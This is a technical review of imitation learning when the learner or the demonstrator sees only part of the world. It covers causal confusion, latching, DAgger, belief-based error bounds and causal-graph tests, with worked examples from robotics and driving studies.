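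Bhatt and colleagues gave the method the agent's true policy and its chance of noticing obstacles when estimating the range and angle of its view, and gave it the policy and the shape of the view when estimating the chance of noticing. Estimating everything at once is much harder. If someone avoids an obstacle in 60% of runs, they may notice it 60% of the time and always avoid what they notice, or they may notice it every time and not mind hitting it in the other 40%. Because a poor view and a careless goal can fit the same movements, it is hard to infer what a mistaken person wants.

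In the human part of the study, eight volunteers used a keyboard to steer a dot through a computer game with fixed and moving obstacles. The game limited their view to a 45-degree cone but always showed the goal. Bhatt and colleagues then trained a policy on the recordings to choose both where to move and where to look. Its paths had an average distance of 11.3 from the human ones, on a measure of how far apart two curves lie, compared with 3.5 for a policy trained the same way on a simulated agent. They also ran the policy on a small real car with a rotating sensor. The car turned its sensor to look around, as the volunteers had done, and steered past stationary obstacles to its goal.

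This is good evidence that a robot can learn to look around from people whose narrow view forced them to. It is weaker evidence that modelling a person's view improves imitation, because the paper reports no collision rates and no comparison with a policy that ignores the view. The volunteers' field of view was also known in advance, so the study never had to infer a real person's view from their movements. The policy acts on the same narrow view that the volunteers had, so the study doesn't test a learner that sees more than they did, such as a car whose scanner covers every direction and would gain nothing by turning it.

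### Causal confusion

An extra input can make a learner perform worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two driving policies trained by behavioural cloning on the same drives. One receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both policies fit the recordings well. The one that cannot see the dashboard also drives well, but the other drives badly because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

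An invented example shows why training favours relying on the light. A recording has 1,000 frames, in which the driver brakes ten times for 20 frames each, and the light in each frame shows whether the pedal was down one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it is 98% accurate. A policy that brakes for pedestrians but gets 3% of frames wrong would score lower. When the first policy drives the car, however, the light is off at the start, so the policy doesn't brake and the light stays off.

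The driver could also see the light but had no reason to act on it. Whether the demonstrator lacked a signal or ignored it makes no difference to the learner, because either way the recording contains an input that didn't affect the decision. Such an input was harmless in the obstacle example because the person detoured regardless of what the sensor registered. Causal confusion requires an input that correlates with the expert's action without causing it, and records of what the expert has just done are especially likely to correlate in this way.

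De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two control tasks and three Atari games. They added the expert's previous action to the learner's input, in the games by drawing a number on the screen, and kept the demonstrations and the network design the same. The policies with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did as well at all. In Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted the expert's actions on unseen demonstrations better than the policy without it, and then played worse. De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, in a realistic video game:

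| | With the car's past positions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied widely, but every measure of driving got worse as the prediction error fell. An engineer who chose between these policies by testing them on held-out demonstrations would pick the wrong one.

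De Haan and colleagues propose training one network to act with any subset of its inputs, by hiding a random selection of them as it learns. They then find which subset works, either by running the resulting policies and comparing their total rewards or by asking the expert about the situations where the policies disagree most. On the control tasks, tens of trial runs recovered most of the lost performance. Trial runs also helped in all three Atari games, but asking the expert did not. The method needs trial runs or the expert's answers because recordings alone generally can't show which inputs caused the expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues tested it only in simplified settings, where they had planted the misleading signal themselves.

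#### Later work

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the case where the misleading signal is the expert's previous action, which it calls the copycat problem. Because the misleading signal is known in advance, the paper can use a simpler method that needs no trial runs. The problem has since changed with the design of policies. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) compares older policies, trained by regression, with modern diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. On three simulated tasks, the diffusion policies relied too little on past actions, so the paper trains them to predict past actions as well as future ones. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) finds that this doesn't always work, and that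 part of the method's benefit comes from reusing a fixed image-processing network from a policy with a short history.

Precise readings of a robot's own position are a more persistent example of a misleading signal, even though they ought to help a policy. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 centimetres high. It succeeded in all 30 trials at that height, but in none of 30 at either 72 or 90 centimetres. When the researchers shifted the robot's reading of its hand position to cancel the change in table height, it succeeded in all 30 trials at each of those two heights. The policy had tied its movements to the position reading, even though the cameras supplied enough information.

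Removing the position reading raised average success from 0% to 85% at new table heights, and from 6% to 64% when objects moved sideways. Removing the overhead camera also helped at new positions. With the table at 100 centimetres, the robot failed every time with that camera and succeeded every time without it, because two wide-angle wrist cameras already showed everything it needed. Zhao and colleagues had kept the table at one height in the demonstrations, which makes this kind of shortcut easy to learn. Training at heights from 75 to 84 centimetres raised success only to about 12%, but both test heights were outside that range, so more varied demonstrations might still solve the problem.

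Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, also found that policies with vision and position readings did worse than policies with vision alone, by 15.8%. To find out when, they let a vision-only policy carry out an assembly task and handed control to the policy with both inputs for ten steps at a time. The switch made little difference while the arm continued a movement, but clearly hurt performance when the arm had to change its motion and locate something. Lu and colleagues attribute this to training, where position readings are simple and reduce the error quickly, leaving the visual part of the network little to learn from. When they weakened the updates from the position readings around changes of motion, the resulting policies beat vision alone, so it isn't always necessary to remove the extra sensor.

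The background can also mislead a policy. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, sideways if nothing lay on top of it and upwards otherwise. In the demonstrations, the sideways pull had appeared with a white background, so the robot often pulled sideways when the background was white, even if another book lay on top and would fall. It succeeded in 44% of trials, and in 84% after the researchers identified the misleading demonstrations and rebalanced the data. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) still treats camera angle, background and lighting as open problems for robot policies that take instructions in words. *GABRIL* (2025) records where the human demonstrator was looking and trains the policy to attend to the same places. Gaze is direct evidence of what the person used, although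 people can look at things without acting on them.

### Can a learner surpass a limited demonstrator?

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) describes five ways an imitator can beat the people it copies. Two apply most directly to demonstrations. People make random errors, which an imitator can average out. If each of many people picks the better route 70% of the time, a robot that always takes the most common choice will be right every time. People also specialise, so an imitator trained on all of them can copy each person in the situations that person knows best. Neither mechanism helps when everyone has the same blind spot. A thousand people who can't see the obstacle will all detour, just as a group of people judging a language model's answers can all miss the same error.

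To do better than all of its demonstrators here, the robot has to try something they never did. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* trains robots to do this by using demonstrations to learn how close each state is to the goal, rather than to copy the demonstrated actions. A state k steps before the end of a demonstration gets a score of δ^k, where δ is slightly below 1, so scores rise towards 1 at the goal. The robot then practises by reinforcement learning, with the rise in score at each step as its reward.

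Earlier methods of this kind gave a score near zero to any state that wasn't in the demonstrations, which discouraged the robot from trying shortcuts. The new method estimates how reliable each score is by running the network several times with random parts switched off. A score counts as reliable if it varies no more across these runs than the scores of demonstrated states do. The method then fills in scores for the unfamiliar states between two states with reliable scores. For example, if the robot leaves the demonstrated path 30 steps from the goal and rejoins it four steps later at a point 10 steps from the goal, the method scores the three states in between as 25, 20 and 15 steps away. Each step of the shortcut then counts as much progress as five demonstrated steps.

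In a grid world, the demonstrator could move only up, down, left and right, while the robot could also move diagonally. The demonstrator took 32 steps, the robot averaged 25.2, and the shortest route takes 24. In a maze where the demonstrator could accelerate only gently, it averaged 264 steps and the robot about 100. An earlier method that also rewards progress averaged 113, so most of the gain came from rewarding progress rather than from the new way of scoring shortcuts.

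The researchers also had people use a game controller to make a simulated WidowX robot arm pick up a cube. The controller moved the arm along one axis at a time, but the trained robot could move along all axes at once. On the real arm, behavioural cloning took 100 seconds. The new method took 11 seconds according to the conference abstract, or 12 according to the paper's text, making it about eight or nine times as fast. The task was simple, since the cube was in one of three fixed places and the robot was given the cube's position directly.

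The paper's introduction mentions that a blocked view can limit an operator, but its mathematical model and all of its experiments restrict only the demonstrator's actions. The results therefore don't show that a robot can overcome the effects of a demonstrator's poor view.

The corridor from the first section gives some reason to expect that it could. A person who can see only one cell each way sets off in the wrong direction half the time. Suppose a robot that can see the goal learns progress scores from this person, with δ = 0.95 as in the paper's grid world. The person's wrong turns lower the score in the middle of the corridor to 0.48, from the 0.60 it would have if they had always walked straight to the goal. But one step towards the goal still scores 0.63 and one step away scores 0.41, so the reward favours moving towards the goal. A robot that copied the person's actions would learn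 to search, but one that learns from these scores should learn to reach the goal in 10 steps, compared with the person's average of 19.

In the obstacle example, the robot could likewise discover that the direct route is faster when its sensor shows a clear path. It would have to practise, probably in a simulator, because it would hit the obstacle while learning what the sensor readings mean. The method also requires a task with a recognisable goal.

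The harder problem is that a person who sees little may be careful for reasons that a measure of progress leaves out. If the obstacle is a heavy crate, a collision delays the robot, so the robot learns to avoid it. If the obstacle is a glass vase that the robot can knock over without slowing down, the direct route is faster whether or not the vase is there. The person's constant detours protected the vase, but a robot rewarded only for progress would learn to skip them.

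## Can memory or more data make up for what the learner cannot see?

Suppose the robot has the imperfect sensor from the second section, which detects the obstacle four times out of five and never gives a false alarm. The obstacle is present in half of all runs, and the sensor takes several readings before the robot sets off. If the sensor's misses are independent, two readings will both miss an obstacle one time in 25, and three will all miss it one time in 125. A robot that remembers its readings can therefore nearly always tell whether the obstacle is there.

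This works because the obstacle stays where it is and each reading adds new evidence about it. If the sensor misses the obstacle because it can't detect glass, it will miss it every time, and more readings won't help. Readings are also no longer useful if the obstacle comes and goes between them, or if they arrive after the robot has chosen its route.

The learner must also keep the evidence until it needs it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, work out the least a learner must remember to reproduce an expert. In their example, a robot sees which side to grasp an object from and which slot to put it in, and then has to wait. Each cue has two possible values, so the robot must carry two bits through the wait, one bit after the grasp and none after the placement. It can forget the slot earlier if a display will show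 it again in time. It never has to remember facts that make no difference to what the expert does. In one of their simulated tasks, an object had one of 512 possible masses, which affected how the arm moved but not which action the expert chose. The trained policies carried almost no information about the mass.

Learning what to remember is harder. On a standard memory test, none of 32 policies learned to reliably hold two or three bits for 100 steps. In a camera-based version of the grasping task with a long wait, ordinary training failed in all eight attempts. Training the memory to predict the expert's later behaviour succeeded in six of eight and raised average success from 8% to 57%. In all of these tasks, the learner's history determines the expert's action, but memory cannot supply a fact that leaves no trace in anything the learner observes.

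### Decodability error and belief contraction

*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures of how much a history helps. Both start from b_h, the learner's belief at step h given its whole history.

Decodability error measures how uncertain this belief remains:

ε_decode(h) = E[1 − max_s b_h(s)]

This is the probability that the learner would be wrong if it named the most likely state, averaged over the histories it might have. In the obstacle example, it falls quickly with each reading, and so does the time a robot loses by copying the person:

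| Readings | Decodability error | Average time of the copying robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 24.5 seconds |
| 1 | 0.1 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 12.2 |

The person averages 12 seconds.

Belief contraction is about how fast old observations stop mattering. Let b̃_h be the belief of a learner that starts with no idea of the state L steps ago and uses only the L most recent observations and the actions between them. The belief contraction error is the average distance between this belief and the full one:

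ε_contract(h; L) = E[Σ_s |b_h(s) − b̃_h(s)|]

Either error can be large while the other is zero. If someone tosses a new coin at every step and never shows it to the learner, decodability error stays at one half, but contraction error is zero because old observations don't help. If someone instead shows the learner a single coin at the start and then hides it, a learner with a full memory has no decodability error, but one that remembers only the last few steps eventually forgets how the coin landed.

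Decodability error matters most for imitation. Because of policy averaging, the copy acts as if it drew a state at random from its belief and did what the expert would do there. The true state and the drawn state each differ from the most likely state with probability ε_decode, so the copy departs from the expert's behaviour with probability at most 2ε_decode at each step. Summing these probabilities over an episode gives an upper bound on how far the copy can fall behind the expert.

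Belief contraction matters most for reinforcement learning. If the last few observations contain nearly everything useful, a reinforcement learning algorithm can treat them together as the state. It doesn't need to infer the true state, as long as it can learn which actions lead to high reward after which observations.

### If the hidden state changes predictably

To compare imitation with reinforcement learning, Song and colleagues define a model called the perturbed Block MDP. At each step, the learner's observation identifies the hidden state unambiguously with probability 1 − δ. With probability δ, it comes from some other distribution and may point to the wrong state. For example, a sensor that shows the true state 99% of the time and anything otherwise fits the model with δ = 0.01.

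In this model, old observations quickly stop mattering. The contraction error is at most 2√S(8δ)^(L/2), where S is the number of hidden states and L is the number of steps of memory. With δ = 0.01, each additional step cuts this bound by about 72%.

Whether decodability error grows over an episode depends on how the hidden state changes. If the dynamics are deterministic, the current state and action determine the next state. A learner that is nearly sure of the current state will therefore be just as sure of the next one, and new observations tend to make it surer. Most of the uncertainty is in the first few steps, and the total does not grow with the length of the episode.

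Song and colleagues use this to prove a guarantee for Forward, a relative of DAgger that trains a separate policy for each step. With unlimited data,

J(π*) − J(π_Forward) ≤ O(δ) + 2H√S(8δ)^(L/2)

J is the total reward over an episode, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. π* is the best policy the learner can follow given its observations, and π_Forward is the policy it learns by imitating the fully informed expert. H is the number of steps in the episode, and L is the number of recent observations the policy uses. O(δ) means at most a constant times δ.

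The second term comes from the learner's short memory. With 100 steps, 100 hidden states and δ = 0.001, it is 1.43 for L = 3, which is too large to guarantee anything because the reward can't exceed 1. It falls to 0.128 for L = 4, 0.011 for L = 5 and 0.001 for L = 6. The first term comes from the early steps, when the learner hasn't yet seen enough to know the state, and a longer memory does not reduce it.

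The bound is more useful for showing how errors scale than for predicting their size. The constant in front of δ is several thousand in the proof, so the first term alone exceeds 1 unless δ is tiny. In the model, each observation error is also independent of the previous one, which is false when something blocks a camera.

A version of the theorem for limited data adds a third term for sampling error, which is the only term that more data can shrink. A longer memory also increases the amount of data the proof requires. Each extra step of memory multiplies that amount by X·A³, where X is the number of possible observations and A is the number of possible actions. With ten observations and four actions, the factor is 640. A neural network that generalises between similar histories may need far less data, but the theorem helps explain why longer memories need more.

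### If the hidden state changes at random

If the dynamics are random, decodability error may never fall. Song and colleagues show this with a simple game. A fair coin is tossed at each of H steps, and the player earns 1/H for naming the side it landed on. The expert sees the coin, but the learner sees only a sensor that shows the wrong side with probability δ ≤ 1/2.

The expert is right every time. The learner is right with probability at most 1 − δ at each step, so it matches the expert in all H steps of the game with probability at most (1 − δ)^H. Its behaviour therefore differs from the expert's by at least 1 − (1 − δ)^H, which is of order min(1, δH). With δ = 0.01 and H = 100, the lower bound is about 0.63. A longer memory doesn't help, because the earlier tosses contain no information about the present one, and more demonstrations don't help either.

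This lower bound applies to behaviour, and the loss of reward can be much smaller. With δ = 0.01, the learner's best policy is to always name the side its sensor shows, which earns 0.99. A copy of the expert names that side 99% of the time and the other side 1% of the time, so it is right 98.02% of the time and earns about 0.98. The shortfall is about 0.01, however long the game lasts.

Small errors matter more when a single mistake makes the whole task fail, as when a robot falls over. Suppose the player wins the game only by getting all 100 tosses right. The best policy for the learner then wins 37% of games, and the copy wins 14%.

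Reinforcement learning can solve the coin game easily, since it only has to learn to follow the sensor. More generally, Song and colleagues prove that in a perturbed Block MDP with δ below 1/8, one reinforcement learning algorithm can make its shortfall as small as desired by using a longer memory. This holds for both random and deterministic dynamics. The algorithm's computing time grows exponentially with the length of the memory, but an imitator can be left with an error that no amount of computing removes.

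### Simulated walkers, dogs and humanoids

Song and colleagues tested these predictions on three simulated tasks: walker-run, dog-walk and humanoid-walk. The expert knew the position and speed of every joint, while the learner saw only images, normally the last three. A single image shows where a leg is but not how fast it is moving. When the researchers trained networks to predict the state from images, the worst errors were mostly in the rotation speeds of ankles, hips and shoulders. The errors were also largest in the first few steps, as the theory suggests, although imperfect training may explain some of them.

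Without random disturbances, behavioural cloning did about as well as the other methods on walker-run but fell behind on the two harder tasks. DAgger did best on all three and took less computing time than reinforcement learning. Imitating an informed expert can therefore work very well even when the learner never sees the full state.

The researchers also varied episode length from 50 to 450 steps. The shortfall of the cloned policies grew strongly with length, while the shortfall of the DAgger policies grew less. Foster and colleagues had earlier found little such growth in similar tasks where the learner could represent the expert's policy. Song and colleagues conclude that missing information may be a more basic cause of compounding errors than a shortage of demonstrations.

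They then added random noise to every motor command in the humanoid and dog tasks. The noise makes it harder to infer how the body is moving now from past images and commands. As the noise increased, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger. Giving DAgger two, three or four images made no clear difference. Reinforcement learning sometimes improved with more images, but training took longer.

These results match the theory's broad prediction, but the connection is weak. A rough measure of belief contraction hardly changed when the researchers added noise, and it was worst in dog-walk, the task where reinforcement learning came closest to the best result. The noise was artificial, and none of the tasks required the agent to search for information, so DAgger's good results don't carry over to problems like Lighthouse.

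### A better expert to copy

Song and colleagues found that learners sometimes do better when they imitate an expert trained with more motor noise than their own environment has, rather than one trained with the same amount. They trained experts with noise levels from 0.1 to 0.5 and had learners imitate each of them, using DAgger, in an environment with noise of 0.2. Some of the experts trained with noise above 0.2 produced substantially better learners than the matched expert in humanoid-walk, and modestly better ones in dog-walk.

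To explain this, they consider uncertainty about the expert's action instead of uncertainty about the state. The action-prediction error is the probability that the learner would be wrong if it guessed the expert's most likely action. An expert is therefore easier to copy if it acts similarly in states the learner cannot tell apart.

Noise could produce such an expert. In an invented example, a robot has to drive through a gap one metre wide, and any path through it is equally good. An expert that steers perfectly might aim five centimetres from the left edge in one state and five centimetres from the right edge in a nearly identical one. If its steering can drift by up to 40 centimetres either way, it has to aim within the middle 20 centimetres, so a learner that can't tell the two states apart has much less variation to average over. If the steering can drift by more than 50 centimetres,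 no aim is completely safe, and the best one may again change a lot from state to state.

Song and colleagues make a similar argument but point out that it doesn't guarantee an improvement. In their experiments, learners that imitated the higher-noise experts generally predicted the expert's actions better, which supports the explanation. The benefit disappeared when the learner's environment had no motor noise, and the ordinary expert was best in that case.

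An expert trained for rougher conditions than the learner will face is not quite optimal for the learner's conditions, but the learner can do better by copying it than by copying an expert that is optimal for them.

### When the learner mistakes its own action for evidence

Memory can also make a learner worse. The copycat policies in the previous section relied on past actions even though they could see what they needed. A related problem affects learners that lack a fact the expert knows, even if they reason perfectly from the demonstrations.

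Suppose the robot makes 20 trips a day, and the obstacle is either there all day or absent all day, with equal probability. The person can see it, and so takes the detour on every trip or on none. The robot can't see it but remembers its earlier trips. In the recordings, a detour on the first trip proves that the obstacle is there:

P(obstacle | the person detoured) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

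On its own first trip, the robot has no information, so it copies the average and chooses at random. Suppose it detours. This detour proves nothing, because the robot was equally likely to take it either way:

P(obstacle | the robot detoured at random) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

But a robot trained on the recordings has learned the first calculation. It treats its own detour as if the person had taken it, and detours for the rest of the day. If it happens to go straight on the first trip, it keeps going straight. On half of those days the obstacle is there, and the robot runs into it. The person never had a collision, so the recordings contain no example of what to do after one. If the robot still keeps going straight, as the person did after a straight first trip, it collides 20 times.

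Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's games learns, correctly, that the box the expert opens contains the prize. If the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the probability is only one half.

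Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, a term from the theory of causal graphs. The model may learn from the results of an action but must not draw any conclusion from having chosen it. The robot can infer from a collision that the obstacle is there, but it can't infer anything from having gone straight. The distinction makes no difference if the learner already knows the hidden fact or if its observations reveal it.

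#### Latching

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that gets feedback and has plenty of time to correct itself. The learner chooses among five slot-machine arms, one of which is correct throughout the episode. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it. After each pull, the learner sees a signal that shows whether the arm was correct, but the signal is sometimes wrong. In some settings, the cloned learner picked an arm at random and kept pulling it, which Swamy and colleagues call latching. After 2,000 steps of feedback, it was still succeeding in only one episode out of five.

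The learner's belief about the correct arm c, after actions a₁, a₂, … and signals o₁, o₂, …, is proportional to one of two products:

- cloned learner: p(c) · Π_i π_E(a_i | c) · P(o_i | a_i, c)
- correct belief: p(c) · Π_i P(o_i | a_i, c)

The extra factor, π_E(a_i | c), is the probability that the expert would have pulled that arm if c were correct. It belongs in the calculation only when the expert pulled the arm, because including it for the learner's own pulls treats the learner's guesses as expert advice.

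Suppose the expert pulls the correct arm 90% of the time and each of the other four 2.5% of the time. Each time the cloned learner pulls an arm, it treats its own pull as evidence that the arm is correct, which multiplies the odds in favour of that arm, against any one of the others, by 36. If the signal is wrong one time in five, a negative signal divides those odds by only 4. So when the learner pulls a wrong arm and receives a negative signal, its odds in favour of that arm still rise ninefold.

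If the signal is wrong only 1% of the time, a negative signal divides the odds by 99, and the learner soon gives up on the arm. The tipping point for this expert is between 2% and 3%. This is consistent with simulations by Swamy and colleagues, in which a slight change in the settings could turn a cloned learner that matched the expert into one that never did.

They also found that a worse expert can be safer to copy, as with the noisy motors. Cloning worked over a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes. An expert who is right only half the time multiplies the odds by 4 instead of 36, so the learner relies less on its own imitation and more on the signal.

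Swamy and colleagues report that engineers have seen latching in self-driving cars, where policies repeat their last steering, braking or acceleration. Removing past actions from the learner's memory does not reliably prevent this. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone's policy copied its last velocity command, and when the researchers withheld the command, the policy relied on the measured velocity instead. A learner may also need to remember its actions to interpret their results. For example, a robot must remember that it went straight to infer from a quick trip that the way is clear.

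### Training on the learner's own trajectories

A better solution is to let the learner act and have the expert label the situations it gets into, as DAgger does. In the obstacle example, the robot sometimes detours on days when the way is clear, and the person tells it to go straight on the next trip. On days when the way is blocked, the person tells it to detour again. In the new data, both answers follow the robot's own detours equally often, so the robot learns that its own detour is no evidence of an obstacle. After a collision, the person always says to detour, so the robot also learns that a collision means the way is blocked.

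The trained robot still chooses at random on the first trip. If it goes straight, it finds out whether the obstacle is there and acts correctly for the rest of the day. If it detours, it learns nothing and chooses at random again on the next trip. On average it makes two uninformed trips, which cost 12.5 seconds more than the person's trips. Over 20 trips, this compares with the other policies as follows:

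| | Average time for 20 trips |
|---|---|
| Person | 240 seconds |
| Best policy without the sensor (go straight once, then act on the result) | 263 |
| Robot trained on its own trips | 265 |
| Robot that always detours | 280 |
| Cloned robot that repeats its first choice | 490 |

The robot trained on its own trips falls 25 seconds behind the person in total, and that total would be about the same after 200 trips. The cloned robot falls another 12.5 seconds behind on every trip.

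Swamy and colleagues prove more generally that, over a long enough episode, a learner trained on its own trajectories matches the expert's average reward under two main conditions. The first is that the learner can eventually identify the hidden fact from its history. This fails if the obstacle moves at random between trips, because what the robot learns on one trip is useless on the next. It also fails if the robot always detours, because it never finds out whether the way is clear. The robot in the example finds out only because it copies one of the person's two choices at random.

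The second condition is that early mistakes are recoverable. The proof shows that the long-run shortfall is at most the learner's remaining error in matching the expert, multiplied by the largest loss that one mistake can cause if an expert takes over afterwards. If the first collision wrecks the robot, the remaining 19 trips don't help. The corresponding limit for cloning adds up the errors from every step, including the first ones, and Swamy and colleagues show that cloning does this badly on some problems.

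They also tested two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, that had to run at a target speed. The expert knew the target, but the HalfCheetah learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly, and the Ant learner didn't see the target until step 200. Giving the learner its last five steps of history made behavioural cloning worse in both tasks. It didn't make DAgger worse, and in the long run it helped DAgger predict the expert's actions more accurately.

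Latching may not explain every advantage of DAgger over cloning. Song and colleagues gave their learners past images but not past actions, and say it is unclear whether latching contributed to the gap they found. To rule out latching in their theory, they have the learner take random actions for the last L steps before each time it asks the expert, so that its recent actions carry no information about the hidden state.

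#### The same number of labels

DAgger usually collects more labels than cloning, so some of its advantage could come from the amount of data. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, separate this effect from the rest of DAgger's advantage. Their robot pushes objects aside to reach a target, and its arm often blocks the camera. A simulated teacher that sees every object supplies the labels. The student has a memory, a partial view and a plan that the teacher made at the start from a complete view of the scene.

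| Where the labels come from | Number of labels | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Situations the teacher got into | 26,373 | 66.7% |
| Situations the student got into | 26,373 | 87.8% |
| Situations the teacher got into | 111,555 | 78.8% |
| Both, collected with DAgger | 111,555 | 90.7% |

Using four times as many demonstrations raised the success rate by 12 percentage points. Labelling situations the student itself reached raised it by 21 points without any extra labels. Memory helped much less than this change in training data. Removing it from the student lowered the success rate from 90.7% to 85.8%.

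The task suits this approach because the student starts with a complete view and then has to track what moves. On a real robot arm, the student succeeded in 90% of 40 trials and took 67 seconds on average. The teacher succeeded in 95%, but it needed a full view of the objects throughout. The robot had to pull its arm out of the way about 17 times per trial to provide that view, and each trial took 193 seconds.

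## Can a causal model show whether imitation will work?

Training on the learner's own trajectories requires an expert who can keep answering questions. Often only a fixed set of recordings is available, and it would help to know before training whether an imitator could match the expert at all. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020) try to determine this from a diagram of which variables cause which.

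Their example uses footage from drones flying over motorways. The data give each car's position and speed, which an engineer could use to train a learner to choose a car's acceleration. But human drivers also react to the tail light of the car in front, which the drone data leave out. The light makes the driver brake and also indicates whether braking is right. A hidden common cause, or unobserved confounder, is a variable that is missing from the learner's data but affects both the expert's action and its outcome.

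The coin toss from the second section, where a correct guess earns 1 and only the expert can see the coin, is the smallest version of the problem. *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses an equivalent game. If the coin is fair, a learner that says heads with probability q earns an average of ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½ for any q. With q = ½, the learner says heads as often as the expert does but earns half as much on average.

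The numerical version of the tail-light example is the same game. Every variable is 0 or 1, ¬ swaps 0 and 1, and a ⊕ b is 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1. Z stands for the recorded positions and speeds and U for an unrecorded influence on the light, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

- tail light: L = Z ⊕ U
- driver's action: X = Z ⊕ ¬L
- reward: Y = X ⊕ Z ⊕ L

The driver earns 1 every time, because the two Zs cancel and ¬L ⊕ L is always 1. Substituting the first line into the other two gives X = ¬U and Y = X ⊕ U. The recorded variable Z drops out, so the driver's action depends only on U, a coin the learner can't see. A learner that copies the driver's action frequencies for each value of Z earns ½.

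### How to read a causal graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. In the tail-light example, arrows run from Z to L, X and Y, from L to X and Y, and from X to Y. A two-headed arrow between two variables means they share a hidden cause, which has no node of its own.

A path is any route along the arrows, ignoring their direction. Whether it makes the variables at its ends correlated depends on what lies between them:

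- In a chain, A → B → C, A and C are correlated, but the correlation disappears among cases with the same B.
- In a fork, A ← B → C, the same is true.
- In a collider, A → B ← C, A and C are uncorrelated, but they become correlated among cases with the same B.

The collider is the least intuitive. Suppose a robot arrives late if the way is blocked or its battery is low, and the two problems are unrelated. If the robot was late and the way was clear, the battery was probably low. Taking B (here, the lateness) into account can therefore open a path at a collider, although it blocks a path at a chain or a fork.

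### A test for a single action

Zhang and colleagues call their test the π-backdoor criterion. They first delete every arrow that leaves the action in the causal diagram. The remaining paths between the action and the reward carry correlations that the action does not cause. Imitation is feasible if some set of variables available to the learner, and unaffected by the action, blocks all of these paths. The learner should then copy the expert's action probabilities given that set alone.

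The reason is visible in the formulas for the outcome y, where z is a value of the chosen set:

- expert: P(y) = Σ P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | x, z)
- learner: P(y) = Σ P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | do(x), z)

The sums run over x and z, and do(x) means that someone sets the action to x, whatever the expert would have chosen. The formulas differ only in the last factor, and blocking all the paths makes those factors equal. In the coin game, the last factor is the chance of winning, which is 1 when the expert says heads but ½ when someone makes the agent say heads.

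The tail-light graph fails the test. Once we delete the arrow from X to Y, the path X ← L → Y remains, and the learner can't block it because L is missing from its data. Suppose instead that the light affects how the driver acts but not how well the action turns out, so there is no arrow from L to Y. Two paths then remain, X ← Z → Y and X ← L ← Z → Y. Taking Z into account blocks both, so this graph passes. The learner still can't predict each of the driver's reactions, but it does as well as the driver on average.

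In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues adapted the motorway data to a graph in which the learner also knows whether the car on the left is braking. Both the unseen tail light and the weather affect that car's braking, and the weather also affects the reward. The left car's braking is therefore a collider, and using it opens a path between action and reward. A policy that used only the front car's speed reproduced the expert's distribution of rewards almost exactly, at a distance of 0.0018, where 0 is a perfect match. Adding the left car's braking as an input made the copy worse, as in causal confusion, and increased the distance to 0.2937.

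Zhang and colleagues prove that the test is both sufficient and necessary for imitation to be "feasible" in a strict sense: one policy, worked out from the recordings, must match the expert in every environment that fits the graph. The obstacle example fails the test because the obstacle affects both the person's route and the travel time. It fails even when the obstacle is so rare that copying the person does little harm. The test also doesn't identify the best policy for a robot without the sensor.

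### When the recordings rescue a failing case

A causal graph contains no probabilities, so when the graph alone isn't enough to find a matching policy, the learner can sometimes find one using probabilities estimated from the recordings. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the action X affects the reward Y only through an intermediate result W, while a hidden variable H affects both X and Y. The expert's action is A ⊕ H, where A is another variable the learner can't see. W equals X in 90% of cases, and the reward is W ⊕ H. A and H are each 1 in 90% of cases.

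The expert earns 0.82 on average. It chooses 0 in 82% of cases, and a clone that chooses 0 equally often earns only 0.70, because its choices no longer depend on H. But a learner that always chooses 0 also earns 0.82. If the recordings include the reward, the learner can work this out without trying it, using what is known as the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w | x) · Σ_x′ P(y | w, x′) · P(x′)

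The first factor is the effect of the action on W, which H does not distort. The rest is the effect of W on the reward. The formula calculates this second effect separately for each action the expert took, which removes the influence of H, and then averages over those actions.

The learner can match this expert only because the expert makes poor use of what it sees. An expert who always chose the opposite of H would earn 0.9, while a policy that doesn't observe H can earn at most 0.82. With a weaker expert, matching may be the wrong aim. If A were 1 in only 70% of cases, the expert would earn 0.66. The learner could match that by choosing 0 three quarters of the time, but it would earn more by choosing 0 every time.

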